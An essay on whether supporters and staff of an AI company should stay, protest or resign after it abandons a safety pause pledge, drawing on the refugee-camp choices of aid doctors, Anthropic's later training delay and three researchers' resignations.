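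Neither choice changed the camps much. Other agencies were there to provide care, so the French withdrawal didn't weaken the militias. The United Nations asked governments for troops to police the camps, but almost none offered any. In early 1995 its refugee agency paid about 1,500 Zairean soldiers to keep order, which reduced crime but left the same men in charge. The Belgian and Dutch sections eventually withdrew too. Armed groups kept raiding Rwanda from the camps until late 1996, when the Rwandan army and Congolese rebels broke them up. Hundreds of thousands of refugees went home, and many of those who fled deeper into Zaire were killed or died of hunger or disease.

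The French section could leave with a clearer conscience because others would treat its patients. If every agency had gone, refugees would have died within weeks. Nobody would starve if every engineer left an AI company, so most AI supporters have less reason to stay than the doctors had. A security engineer may be an exception if her departure would make a dangerous model easier to steal.

The doctors who stayed hoped to have influence, but mostly they did not. A supporter who stays at an AI company for the same reason could write down two or three changes she expects to help bring about, such as outside review of every Risk Report, and a date by which she will leave if none of them has happened.

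### Anthropic's later concessions

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* added that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, and it had already let METR examine internal data and interview staff.

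Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace (2 × 46 ÷ 52). The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

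Still, the delay is evidence in the company's favour. If the donor whose trust had fallen to 37 per cent thinks a reliable company would be twice as likely to delay as an unreliable one, her trust should rise to about 54 per cent. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that test, but a much longer delay might.

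The concessions don't restore the pledge. Anthropic has again said that it will wait until it is satisfied with its safety work, but it decides what counts as satisfactory and could change its mind without breaking any rule. Amodei also wrote that he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. A supporter who relied on the old pledge has a better reason to stay than she had in March, but she no longer has her original reason.

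### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and Ivan Vendrov all left Anthropic with doubts about what it was doing, but none of them clearly left because it dropped the pause pledge.

| Who | When he left | What he said | Timing and the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendrov | April 2023 | His gut told him "we're not doing what matters" | Anthropic hadn't made it yet |
| Sharma | February 2026 | The "world is in peril" | Anthropic dropped it about two weeks later |
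| Coxon | September 2026 | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Anthropic had dropped it more than six months earlier |

Vendrov held a junior role. NDTV reports that within weeks of joining, he began to doubt that work such as automating customer support matched the company's mission. He also doubted that its safety methods would keep working as models grew. He couldn't win the arguments with his colleagues, and for months he took this as a reason to work harder and find better evidence. He left after about eight months, before any of his shares vested. His case is a reason not to put off leaving until you can out-argue all your colleagues, since clever people can defend a plan for a long time before it fails.

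Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Sharma's concerns included bioterrorism. According to Thomas, staff could see drafts of the new policy for about three months before Anthropic published it, so Sharma may have known about it in advance. He didn't publicly link his resignation to the policy.

Coxon's accusation was more specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had and were racing anyway. Two colleagues who stayed then publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Their support probably made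 Coxon's resignation more effective, since readers can dismiss one departing engineer more easily than two people who still work there.

### From protest to open opposition

A supporter who thinks a developer has broken its word doesn't have to choose between silence and resignation. She could go through these steps in order:

1. Object in writing, and ask who made the decision and when.
2. Say publicly what has changed, and correct anything she has told others.
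3. Withhold part of her support, for example by refusing to work on the next model or by giving only to safety research.
4. Withdraw altogether.
5. Oppose the company openly, for example by campaigning for laws that would bind it.

An employee should usually take the milder steps first, because she can move from a letter of protest to a resignation but can't easily go back. She needs a date for taking the next step, or she may protest for years. A grave or hidden breach can justify skipping steps. If a company secretly released a model that had failed its tests, an engineer who knew shouldn't spend three months on the mildest step.

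An announced revision like Anthropic's seems to oblige anyone who vouched for the pledge to take step two, and anyone who relied on it to take step three or four unless she finds another good enough reason to stay. It doesn't oblige every supporter to reach step four. The MisAnthropic Statement is an example of step five.

### What leavers still owe

An engineer who resigns stops contributing to the next model, but her earlier code is still running. If the company was doing wrong while she worked there, she is still responsible for her part in it, and giving away her shares wouldn't fulfill all her obligations.

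She also owes an honest explanation to people who followed her. If she persuaded friends to join, she should tell them why she left, naming specific decisions when she can do so without revealing secrets that would help someone steal or misuse a model. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, so she should have little reason to stay vague.

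An employee who resigns should think about where she goes next. If she leaves Anthropic because it races too fast and then does the same work for a less careful rival, she makes the danger worse. She should also leave her old team in a safe state, particularly if she guarded something that others might steal.

Finally, she should remain fair to the company. Vendrov warns that he was writing largely from memory about a short period in a junior job, and that his experience doesn't describe Anthropic as a whole. People will believe a critic who once worked there more readily than they believe outsiders, so she should be just as quick to tell them when the company keeps its word.
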